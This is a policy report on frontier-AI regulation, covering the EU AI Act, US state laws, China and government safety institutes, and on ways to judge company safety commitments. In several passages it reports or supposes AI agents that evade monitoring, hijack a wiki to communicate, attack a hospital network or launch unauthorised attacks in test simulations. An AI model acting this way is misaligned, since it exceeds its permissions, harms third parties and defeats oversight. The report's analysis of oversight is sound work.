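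OpenAI also filed an incident report about agents that had taken over a dormant German wiki and used it to message one another. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the takeover happened in the spring, but the Commission confirmed the filing only in September and would not say when it had received the report. The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", so whether OpenAI complied could depend on when it filed.

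No fine or recall under these rules had become public by early December. The AI Office has demanded information that the companies had not volunteered, but there is no public evidence yet that it has made a developer change a model or hold one back.

The EU AI Office has limited capacity. Its unit that evaluates models started enforcement with 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A small unit can still read Model Reports and choose a few companies to investigate, but it would struggle to repeat the developers' tests.

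A harder question is whether the Act covers the hacks at all. It exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the escaped models. The exemption makes sense because a laboratory often cannot know what risks a model poses until it has built and tested it. But it does not cover testing "in real world conditions". It is debatable whether an accidental escape counts as such testing, since the companies had not meant to test their models on real victims. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told MLex (2026) that the Act should not create "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world.

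If the lawyers who favour a broad exemption are right, the Act will be weakest when frontier developers use powerful models internally for months before release. Signatories of the Code have agreed to manage risks during development too, but the Commission might be unable to fine them for failing to do so.

Recent delays to the AI Act affect responsible AI work more than frontier safety. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to December 2, 2027. Systems built into regulated products have until August 2, 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A company whose hiring model rejects too many women has about another year before the Act's main duties apply to it, although ordinary discrimination law already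 applies.

### State laws without a federal one

The United States has no federal statute that makes developers test for severe risks or publish a safety policy. The Trump administration has used an executive order to set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models. The order left the director of the National Security Agency to decide how much training computation would bring a model under the scheme, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. In August 2026, Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* noted a report that the White House might consider an independent regulator.

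The administration has also tried to discourage state AI laws through a late 2025 executive order, which aimed to limit them with Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York’s AI safety and transparency bill*. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, so they stand unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down.

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. New York and Illinois use much the same definitions. A developer based elsewhere is covered if people in the state can use its models, so a company could not avoid these duties just by moving its headquarters.

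A fixed threshold becomes less reliable as training methods improve. If computing power becomes three times as effective every year, as in an example in Anthropic's policy, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about a ninth of that in two years. A large developer would still be covered because of its earlier models, but it would not have to publish a report on a new model that fell below the threshold. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027, which could correct this.

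Under SB 53, a large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The text of the law, reproduced by the law firm Sidley, requires the framework to describe how the developer applies recognised standards, sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, decides whether its safeguards are adequate, uses outside evaluators and protects unreleased models from theft. When it releases a new frontier model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessment and say how far outsiders took part.

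The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, normally every three months, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). This gives California information about unreleased models. The EU may have trouble getting such information if the research exemption is broad. But California receives only a summary of the company's own assessment, and the law does not give the office power to test the model.

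New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The compromise used much of California's text and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, but it kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026.

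New York also created a specialist office within its Department of Financial Services and gave it power to make rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The department already supervises banks and insurers, so it has more experience examining companies than California's emergency planners have.

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require an outside audit. From January 1, 2028, large developers must hire an independent third party each year to check their compliance, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers will be legally required to let the auditor in, but they will still choose and pay the auditor,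 as companies do with their accountants.

### A serious incident in January 2027

Suppose that on Monday, January 11, 2027, a large developer discovers that one of its AI agents has hidden its activity from the company's monitoring and broken into a hospital's network. Equipment stops working and a patient is injured. The agent was doing routine programming for the company, not taking a safety test. The company already sells the same model in the EU and has signed the EU's Code of Practice.

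| | Who receives the report | When the first report is due | Maximum fine for failing to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services | January 26 | $1 million per violation |
| New York | The new office in the Department of Financial Services | January 14 | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeated violation |
| European Union | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | January 16 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

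If patients are still in danger when the company discovers the attack, both states require it to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. In New York the 72 hours begin when the developer determines or reasonably believes that an incident has occurred, according to the legislation tracker PolicyRisk. A company therefore cannot delay the report until its investigation is finished.

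The EU deadline depends on the kind of harm. Under the Code, the company must report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office within five days. It would have ten days to report a death and fifteen to report serious harm to someone's health, so the deadline for the breach comes first in this case. If the attack had seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, the company would have only two days. A developer that had not signed the Code would have no fixed deadline, but the Act would still require it to report without undue delay.

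In the EU, the developer must also update its report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that. The final report must analyse the root cause, including which safeguards failed and what the model was asked to do. This information could help other developers prevent a similar attack if the AI Office finds a way to share the lessons without exposing secrets.

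The public would probably learn little from these reports. California's are exempt from public records requests, and even the version that legislators receive may omit what the company calls trade secrets, according to CalMatters (2025). The Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary that doesn't name companies, with the first due on January 1, 2027. New York's reports are also confidential.

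The fines also differ greatly in size. For a company with annual revenue of €20 billion, the EU's maximum is €600 million. California's maximum for one violation is about €1 million, so a large developer has more reason to worry about the publicity than the fine. These fines are for breaking the reporting rules, and the injured patient would have to sue for compensation under ordinary law.

California's SB 53 counts loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, so a developer might not have to report a case in which nobody was hurt. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get round its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. An attack like the one on Hugging Face could therefore be a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU's Code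 but fall outside California's definition of a critical safety incident.

### Duties that companies write for themselves

SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly require a developer to publish its own rules and follow them. Neither law sets a maximum level of risk or a test that every model must pass. This approach was chosen partly for political reasons. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter Californian bill in 2024, and New York's governor removed the release ban from the RAISE Act. The reasons were also scientific, since researchers do not agree on how to measure some of the risks. A legislature that fixed today's tests in law could make companies keep using them long after better ones existed. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the approach as starting with structured transparency to gather evidence for later regulation.

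Supporters say the laws turn developers' promises into legal duties. Before 2026, a developer that ignored its framework risked embarrassment. Now California's attorney general can seek a fine. The developer also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework, and it must publish any material change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days. These rules make it harder for a developer to weaken its framework unnoticed, and they give employees who know about a breach a specific violation to report.

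The objection is that such a law penalises precision. One developer might promise four weeks of biological testing by two outside groups before each release, while another promises "appropriate testing". If both test for three weeks with one group, only the first has broken the law, and its lawyers would advise it to promise less the next year.

A dispute in February 2026 partly supports both arguments. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as High risk in cybersecurity, and the group argued that the company's framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment that OpenAI had not put in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had intended the safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. SB 53 made the company's conduct a possible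 offence, but OpenAI could still defend itself by citing ambiguity in a framework it had written.

Developers can also keep their more ambitious promises out of the documents the law requires. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and still described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The rule against misleading statements about catastrophic risk may still apply to what Anthropic says about the voluntary policy, but failing to follow that policy does not automatically breach SB 53. About two months after publishing the framework, Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause. The timing fits the theory that legal duties make companies cautious about promises, but Anthropic gave other reasons, and its separate compliance document makes the theory less convincing here.

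An Illinois auditor could catch a developer that falsely claims to have run a test. But a developer whose framework promises very little can pass every audit without making its models safer. New York's new office has a better chance of dealing with vague promises if it uses its rulemaking power to require more specific frameworks. The EU's AI Office can go further and decide that a developer's safeguards are inadequate even if the developer has followed its own framework.

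No fine under SB 53 appears to have become public by early December 2026, eleven months after the law took effect. New York's and Illinois's laws had not yet taken effect. It is too early to conclude from this that the state laws are ineffective, particularly since incident reports are confidential. Their most likely benefit so far is that they make it riskier for developers to lie about safety. The evidence that they have raised any developer's standards is much weaker.

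### Prior review in China and lighter laws elsewhere

China comes closest to requiring approval before launch. Under its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm if it offers a public service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. This covers most chatbots. The procedure is legally a filing, but in practice the Cyberspace Administration of China reviews the application, and a company cannot safely launch without passing that review.

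The tests mainly cover content. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 lists 31 kinds of risk, including content that undermines socialist values, discrimination and violations of privacy. The company builds a set of questions that the model should refuse and must show that the model refuses at least 95% of a sample of them. Since September 2025, services have also had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video, visibly and in the file's metadata. Local regulators have ordered websites to stop offering services that had not been through the procedure.

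A Chinese regulator can keep a product off the market, which no American state regulator can do under the new laws. But it uses this power mostly to control the content that models produce for the public. A model could pass the content tests and still be able to help a skilled hacker. The measures exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, so internal use is a gap in China as well. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from September 2025, discusses weapons and loss of control, but it is guidance and carries no penalties.

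South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. It requires companies to tell users about generative AI and sets extra duties for "high-impact" uses such as medical care and hiring. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must also assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, and large foreign companies need a representative in the country. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is trivial for a frontier developer, and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines. The government can also order a company to correct or stop a violation, but the penalty for ignoring that order is the same 30 million won.

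Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, imposes no fines. Under the act, businesses should cooperate with government policy, and the government can investigate cases in which AI has infringed people's rights and then give guidance. Japanese companies often follow official guidance that they could legally ignore. An American developer might not do so if the guidance delayed a profitable model.

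The United Kingdom has no general AI statute. Regulators apply existing laws to AI in their fields: the Information Commissioner's Office deals with personal data, the Financial Conduct Authority with financial firms and Ofcom with online platforms. These laws can be tougher than the new American ones. In January 2026, after people used X's Grok chatbot to make sexualised images of real people, Ofcom opened an investigation into X under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. The European Commission opened an investigation of Grok that month under the EU's law on digital platforms, months before it could enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models.

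This approach works best when the harm resembles one that a regulator already handles. If an AI agent escaped from a London laboratory and caused damage, a data protection case or a criminal investigation could follow. But no British regulator has a specific duty to ask the developer beforehand whether its containment works. The government can test advanced models through its AI Security Institute, but developers take part voluntarily.

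## What government safety institutes do

A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and advises on their risks, usually without the power to block the models. Before 2023, governments mostly had to ask the companies that built the most advanced models what those models could do. Britain then began hiring its own researchers to find out, and other countries followed.

### From a summit to permanent offices

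In April 2023 the British government set aside an initial £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI. That November it hosted the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park, where governments and leading developers agreed to cooperate on testing. The British government also turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the United States announced its own. The British institute has since survived a change of government. In about two years it studied more than 30 advanced systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

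| Country | Body | Where it sits | Started |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | November 2023 |
| United States | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | Department of Commerce | Announced November 2023 |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | February 2024 |
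| Singapore | AI Safety Institute | Nanyang Technological University | May 2024 |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | November 2024 |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | Network of universities and research bodies | Announced January 2025 |
| China | China AI Safety and Development Association | Network of existing research bodies | February 2025 |

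The American centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

South Korea's AI Basic Act provides for a safety institute. Britain's institute is a research organisation inside a government department, so ministers could redirect it without asking Parliament. China's association mainly represents Chinese researchers in discussions abroad and has no part in the official review that AI services must pass before launch.

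Governments agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to connect their institutes, and the network first met in San Francisco that November. Its ten founding members included Kenya and the European Union, but not India or China. The members compare testing methods and sometimes test the same models together. In one exercise they tested models in ten languages, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language. The network cannot give orders to developers or its own members.

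### Changes of name and mandate

In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on severe risks such as weapons and cyberattacks, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

The United States went further in June 2025 and dropped "safety" from the name of its institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its instructions were to study national security risks and to resist burdensome regulation of American companies abroad. It got its present name in the autumn of 2026, around the time President Trump ordered that the term "Artificial Intelligence" be replaced with "Super Intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the order on September 29.

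The American centre has also had unstable leadership. According to ABC News, it hired a director in April 2026 who lost the job within days, and the next director resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute has been acting director since. The centre stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). An official there attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics told ABC News that the White House might soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others expected the move to bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, since an office close to the president may find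 it easier to get an executive's attention but harder to publish awkward findings.

### How a test before release works

The American and British institutes rely on voluntary agreements with developers to test their models. In August 2024, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release.

The voluntary American scheme is based on an executive order signed on June 2, 2026, which asks developers to give the government up to 30 days with a powerful model before other trusted partners receive it. A draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* reports that agencies use a classified assessment of cyber abilities to decide which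 models the scheme covers. The National Security Agency runs these assessments, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), so part of the work is done outside the civilian centre.

The administration finished the detailed rules in August but had not released them by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore could not check whether a company had done what the government asked.

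Next, the developer provides the model, sometimes in a version that ordinary customers can't get, with safeguards switched off. Testers need this version to distinguish what the model is able or inclined to do from what the developer's filters prevent.

Before GPT-6 Astra's release, the British institute used such a version to test whether the model would attack off-limits systems during a cybersecurity exercise. Another AI model simulated everything Astra could reach, so no real system was in danger. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra attempted unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

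The developer then learns the results and decides what to do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated September 3, has short sections on the British institute's tests of the model's alignment and of how easily people can monitor it, so OpenAI had at least some results by then. On September 28, the institute published its own report on the simulated attacks. For more than three weeks after the release, the public had to rely mainly on OpenAI's document for the institute's findings.

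### The December 2026 report on Astra

On December 1 the institute published the results of testing three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range. A cyber range is a simulated network for practising attacks and defence, and this one imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, were already in public use, so the report could inform later decisions about them but not their original releases.

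Zero Energy is a hacking test that, unlike most, has no weakness planted for the model to find. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the institute built it with SpecterOps, a security company, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its defences. Testers told the models to take control of the simulated company's research systems, but not how to do it.

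Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin (2026) reports 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra. If its true success rate were below about 78%, twelve successes in a row would happen less than 5% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. A typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

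In April, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an easier range, a simulated attack on a small and weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) concluded that the ability of AI models to carry out cyberattacks had advanced rapidly since then, and that the two Astra models could compromise a better-protected network without human help.

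The test conditions limit how far this result applies to real companies. The institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. The network had automatic protection on its computers, but nobody was watching for intruders or responding to alarms. One Windows security feature was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest updates. A mistake in the network's set-up also let the models start with more access than the designers intended.

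All of this made the attack easier than it would be against an alert defender. GPT-5.6 Sol still failed, which suggests that the network was not trivial to break into. Other conditions probably held the models back. Nobody guided them, and the institute thinks bigger budgets or better supporting software could improve the results. The institute did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

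The institute said the result supported OpenAI's rating of both models as Critical for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level by devising and carrying out new attack strategies against well-protected targets, given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy tests a similar ability, although on a simulated target. OpenAI had given GPT-6 Astra the rating three months earlier, but independent confirmation is still useful, especially to readers who suspect a developer of exaggerating its model's power.

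The range is now less useful for measuring progress among the most capable models, because a model that succeeds every time cannot score any higher. The institute would need a harder range or live defenders to detect further improvement.

### Advice without a veto

None of the national institutes can compel a developer to hand over a model or block its release. The American order explicitly states that it gives no authority to require licences or advance clearance for AI models, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. The EU's AI Office and China's internet regulator, which are regulators rather than testing institutes, have stronger legal powers.

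The White House has put more pressure on developers than the order's wording suggests. In July 2026 it began dictating which companies could use the newest models, according to two people cited in CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). CNBC also reported that the administration had asked OpenAI to limit access to GPT-5.6. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases. A company that wants federal contracts or fears new regulation may find such a request hard to refuse, whether or not it is legally binding. But the pressure came from the president's staff, and there is no public evidence that a finding by the testing centre prompted the request.

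Six developers have joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ABC News reported that by November the administration had not explained how it would check that the companies were keeping to it. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the administration may let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards. If it does, the government centre could be advising on rules that the companies write.

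### Whether findings have changed a release

Developers have changed their safeguards in response to safety institutes' findings, but none is publicly known to have delayed a release because of one. In September 2025 OpenAI said that the American centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which the company fixed within one business day. It also said that the British institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, some of which led to engineering fixes. Anthropic said the same month that it had restructured its safeguards because government testers had found a general way around them.

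These are the companies' own accounts, and companies have little reason to publicise findings they ignored. Still, the fixes are specific, and without the institutes developers would have left some vulnerabilities open for longer. All these fixes made the product safer without stopping its sale, so they do not show how a developer would respond to a problem it could not patch.

The Astra simulations come closer to that problem, because a tendency to exceed limits is harder to fix than a broken filter. OpenAI went ahead with the release. It may have adjusted the model or its monitoring after hearing from the institute, but the public record does not show that it did. It would help to know when OpenAI received each finding and what it changed before September 3.

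A government can also act on a finding without the developer. After the December report, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to reassess their risks. If those organisations improve their defences, the test will have reduced the harm from Astra and similar models even if OpenAI changed nothing.

### Secrets, consent and recruitment

Government testers can have security clearances, which let them use classified knowledge about weapons and hostile states. A private evaluator may be able to measure whether a model explains a dangerous procedure, but not whether the explanation includes the step that a real weapons programme is missing. Institutes also don't sell AI models or depend on fees from developers. They aren't completely impartial, though, because a government may want its own companies to succeed, and the US centre has "innovation" in its name.

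Access that depends on the developer's consent has proved fragile, and that consent may not be enough. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes a Politico report that in September 2026 the White House asked the two companies not to give new models to the British institute until American officials had tested them. The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before sharing the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). By the time the request became known, the companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The British institute could presumably have used the public versions, like any customer, but not versions with the safeguards removed.

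The administration reversed the request within weeks, according to a Telegraph account carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). British testers could again receive American models early, but the episode showed that a foreign government could interrupt their work without breaking any law or agreement. A British law could require developers to provide a model before selling it in Britain, but it would have less effect on models that a company uses only in its American offices.

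The institutes also have to contain the models they test. The British institute, AISI, has published a report on an incident in which an AI agent took unauthorised actions during a routine cyber test. On October 1 it described the security changes it had made to its testing and the work that remained. Publishing this information helps other testers, who also need to contain dangerous tests carefully.

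Institutes recruit from the companies they examine, because few other people know how to do this work. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before the British institute hired him to lead its research. Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024, and later joined the board of OpenAI's Foundation. People with this experience know where to look for problems, but they may go easy on former colleagues or a possible future employer. Governments could publish which staff have withdrawn from which tests, and require a waiting period before testers join a company whose models they have assessed. A long waiting period would make hiring harder, though, and institutes already struggle to match the developers' pay.

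## How to tell a working institution from a signal

Safety institutes can point to particular flaws that developers fixed, but most institutions leave no such evidence. An outsider sees a council, a policy or an announcement and has to guess whether it affects what the company builds. Biddle and colleagues wrote their paper on ethics washing for outsiders who are not AI experts but still have to decide which products to use and which laws to support.

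### When an ethics office has power

Biddle and colleagues judge an ethics office by its power, using a theory of organisations from 1971. Under this theory, a powerful unit handles uncertainty that matters to the rest of the organisation, such as how users or regulators will react to a product. Nobody else can easily do its work, perhaps because few people understand both ethics and machine learning. Other units also depend on its work, whereas no team at Google depended on the 2019 advisory council.

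Companies seldom make an ethics office central without pressure. Biddle and colleagues think that pressure could come from customers and campaigners, from regulators, or from the people a company most needs to keep, such as major investors and engineers with scarce skills. They expect all of these pressures to be hard to sustain. Campaigners run short of money, some politicians depend on donations from technology firms, and well-meaning executives also have financial interests.

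To judge whether an office has power, it helps to ask whether any project needs its approval, whether it has ever refused it, and whether other teams follow its requirements. Its budget, its size compared with the research teams, and who can dismiss its members also matter, because even a powerful office can be part of ethics washing. It may be too small for the company, or managers may skip its review when a deadline is close, as apparently happened when Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India. An office can also protect research subjects' consent while helping to hide misconduct elsewhere.

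Biddle and colleagues argue that a company that advertises its ethics office takes on a duty to answer serious questions about it, so silence, a refusal or a link to marketing material is a reason to suspect ethics washing. Silence from a company that made no such claims is much weaker evidence. This seems right, although a company's lawyers may advise silence for other reasons. Biddle and colleagues also consider detailed, favourable answers good reason to believe that an office is genuine. But a skilled communications department can write such answers about a weak office, so an investigator also needs documents or other witnesses.

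An office can have power and still be merely symbolic, although they argue that it cannot. Suppose a law forbids any release without a form signed by the ethics office, and the office signs every form it receives. Closing the office would halt all the company's releases, so it is central, yet it has never changed a product. An investigator therefore has to look at the company's decisions as well as its structure.

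### Five practical tests

The following questions apply to a policy, a law or a contract as well as to an office.

1. Did it cost the developer something? The cost could be money, computing power, a customer or a launch date. It has to be a cost the developer actually paid, which rules out OpenAI's pledge of computing power to its Superalignment team if, as Fortune reported, the company never delivered it.
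2. Did it change a decision? To answer this, an investigator needs to know what the developer had planned, for instance from an early release schedule or a list of features.
3. Did the developer fix the rule beforehand? If it can choose the standard after seeing the test results, it can justify almost any decision. A later change may be an improvement, but then the old rule did not constrain the developer when it applied.
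4. Can outsiders verify it? METR found the flaws in Anthropic's staff survey because it could read the questions. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether its safety committee has ever halted a release, because the committee's chair would not say.
5. Did it survive a change of leadership or market pressure? Axon's ethics board did not survive its chief executive's plan for armed drones. A new institution cannot pass this test yet, however well designed it is.

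An institution could pass on all five questions and still enforce a useless safety test, a problem known as means-ends decoupling. The questions can show that an institution changes what the developer does, but not that this makes the public safer.

### How much one act should count

Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a developer's safety policy is binding, meaning the developer follows it even when that is expensive, or a mere signal. The developer then does something that looks responsible. How far this should change the person's mind depends on the likelihood ratio:

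P(act | binding institution) ÷ P(act | mere signal)

The first term is the probability that a developer with a binding institution would act this way, and the second is the probability that a developer that was only signalling would. The new odds are the original odds multiplied by the ratio of the first to the second. The original odds in this table are 1 to 1, and the probabilities are invented to illustrate the calculation.

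| What the developer does | Probability if binding | Probability if a mere signal | Likelihood ratio | New probability that the policy is binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes a safety framework | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.12 | 53% |
| Publishes no framework | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 25% |
| Accepts a costly delay | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 83% |
| Accepts no costly delay | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.56 | 36% |

Publishing a framework barely changes the odds, because almost every developer would do it. A costly delay raises the odds to 5 to 1, because a developer that was only signalling would usually avoid the expense. With these numbers, a missing framework is stronger evidence against a developer than a published one is in its favour.

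Several weak signs do not necessarily add up to a strong one. Five acts with a ratio of 1.12 each would give a combined ratio of about 1.7 only if they were independent of each other. A set of principles, a framework and a web page about responsibility may all come from the same few employees, in which case the second and third add little evidence to the first.

The ratio for a given act can also change. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework, so even a developer with no interest in safety has a reason to publish one, and publication has become still weaker evidence. A delay is also weak evidence if the developer had another reason for it, such as an unfinished model or a shortage of chips. If a developer that was only signalling would have delayed with probability 0.4, the ratio falls from 5 to 1.25.

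Nobody can estimate these probabilities properly, because there are too few records of developers whose institutions are known to be binding or symbolic. The calculation is still useful because it makes people state what they disagree about. For example, someone who thinks a delay is good publicity will assign a high probability to a delay even when the institution is symbolic, and others can ask for evidence.

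### The AI Safety Index

Several outside groups grade developers. The broadest recent attempt is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published in July. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, covering 37 indicators in six areas, from tests for dangerous abilities to whistleblowing. They used public documents, news reports and benchmark results. They also sent each company a survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered.

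Seven outside reviewers then graded the areas they knew about and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 for an F to 4.0 for an A. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Meta received a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. The lowest grades were for plans to control AI systems that match or exceed human abilities, where no company scored above a D+.

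The reviewers also wanted OpenAI to remove its leaders' ability to override the Safety Advisory Group. They could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives.

The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

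This finding is probably the most useful in the index, because it concerns whether companies keep their rules under market pressure, and anyone can check it by comparing old and new versions of their policies. It does not show that any of the four companies has released a model that its earlier policy would have stopped. Anthropic still came first because the overall grade is an average of six areas and its rivals had also weakened their policies.

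### The White House and Seoul commitments

In 2023, fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as outside testing, security and public reporting, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gives a company a point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described.

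The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. One point required evidence that the company had a trust and safety team and gave it adequate resources or authority. Only Google and Inflection received that point. OpenAI and Anthropic did not, despite their high overall scores.

Some of the other scores are less informative. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated sound and images, but many got full credit because they made no models that produce either. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with two child safety organisations, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation. They had decided to credit constructive steps even where a company's other conduct conflicted with them.

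The paper also gives two average scores for protecting models from theft, 17% and 23%. They differ because the paper lists Palantir in one place as scoring zero and in another as getting full marks. Mistakes like this are easy to make with 480 judgements. Two of the researchers scored each one independently and agreed on 76% of them before discussing the rest. They disagreed partly because the commitments were so vague.

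The study cannot show which of the companies' actions resulted from their promises. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69% and the next eight averaged 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. They recommend that companies report what they changed after making a commitment, which would help show what effect the promises had.

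Sixteen companies made a promise that is easier to check at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, which was to publish safety frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) lists published frameworks from ten of them, and from Magic and Nvidia, which were not among the original sixteen. The six missing companies are IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu, now called Z.ai. The Future of Life Institute found that Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework in 2026. Counting frameworks gives Cohere, whose framework sets no capability thresholds, the same credit as companies with much more specific policies.

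### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on whether they disclosed 100 kinds of information about their models, from the sources of training data to whether anyone reviews a model before release. One indicator covers how a company divides computing power among its teams, information that would have helped outsiders check whether OpenAI kept its promise to Superalignment.

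The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. IBM was also the only company to give outsiders such as auditors access to its training data, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

The fall in the average exaggerates the change in companies' behaviour. The researchers replaced 55 of the indicators, left only nine unchanged and made several stricter. They also added companies they had not scored before, including the two that scored lowest. Some of the decline is real, though. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used to train its model, but in 2025 it did not.

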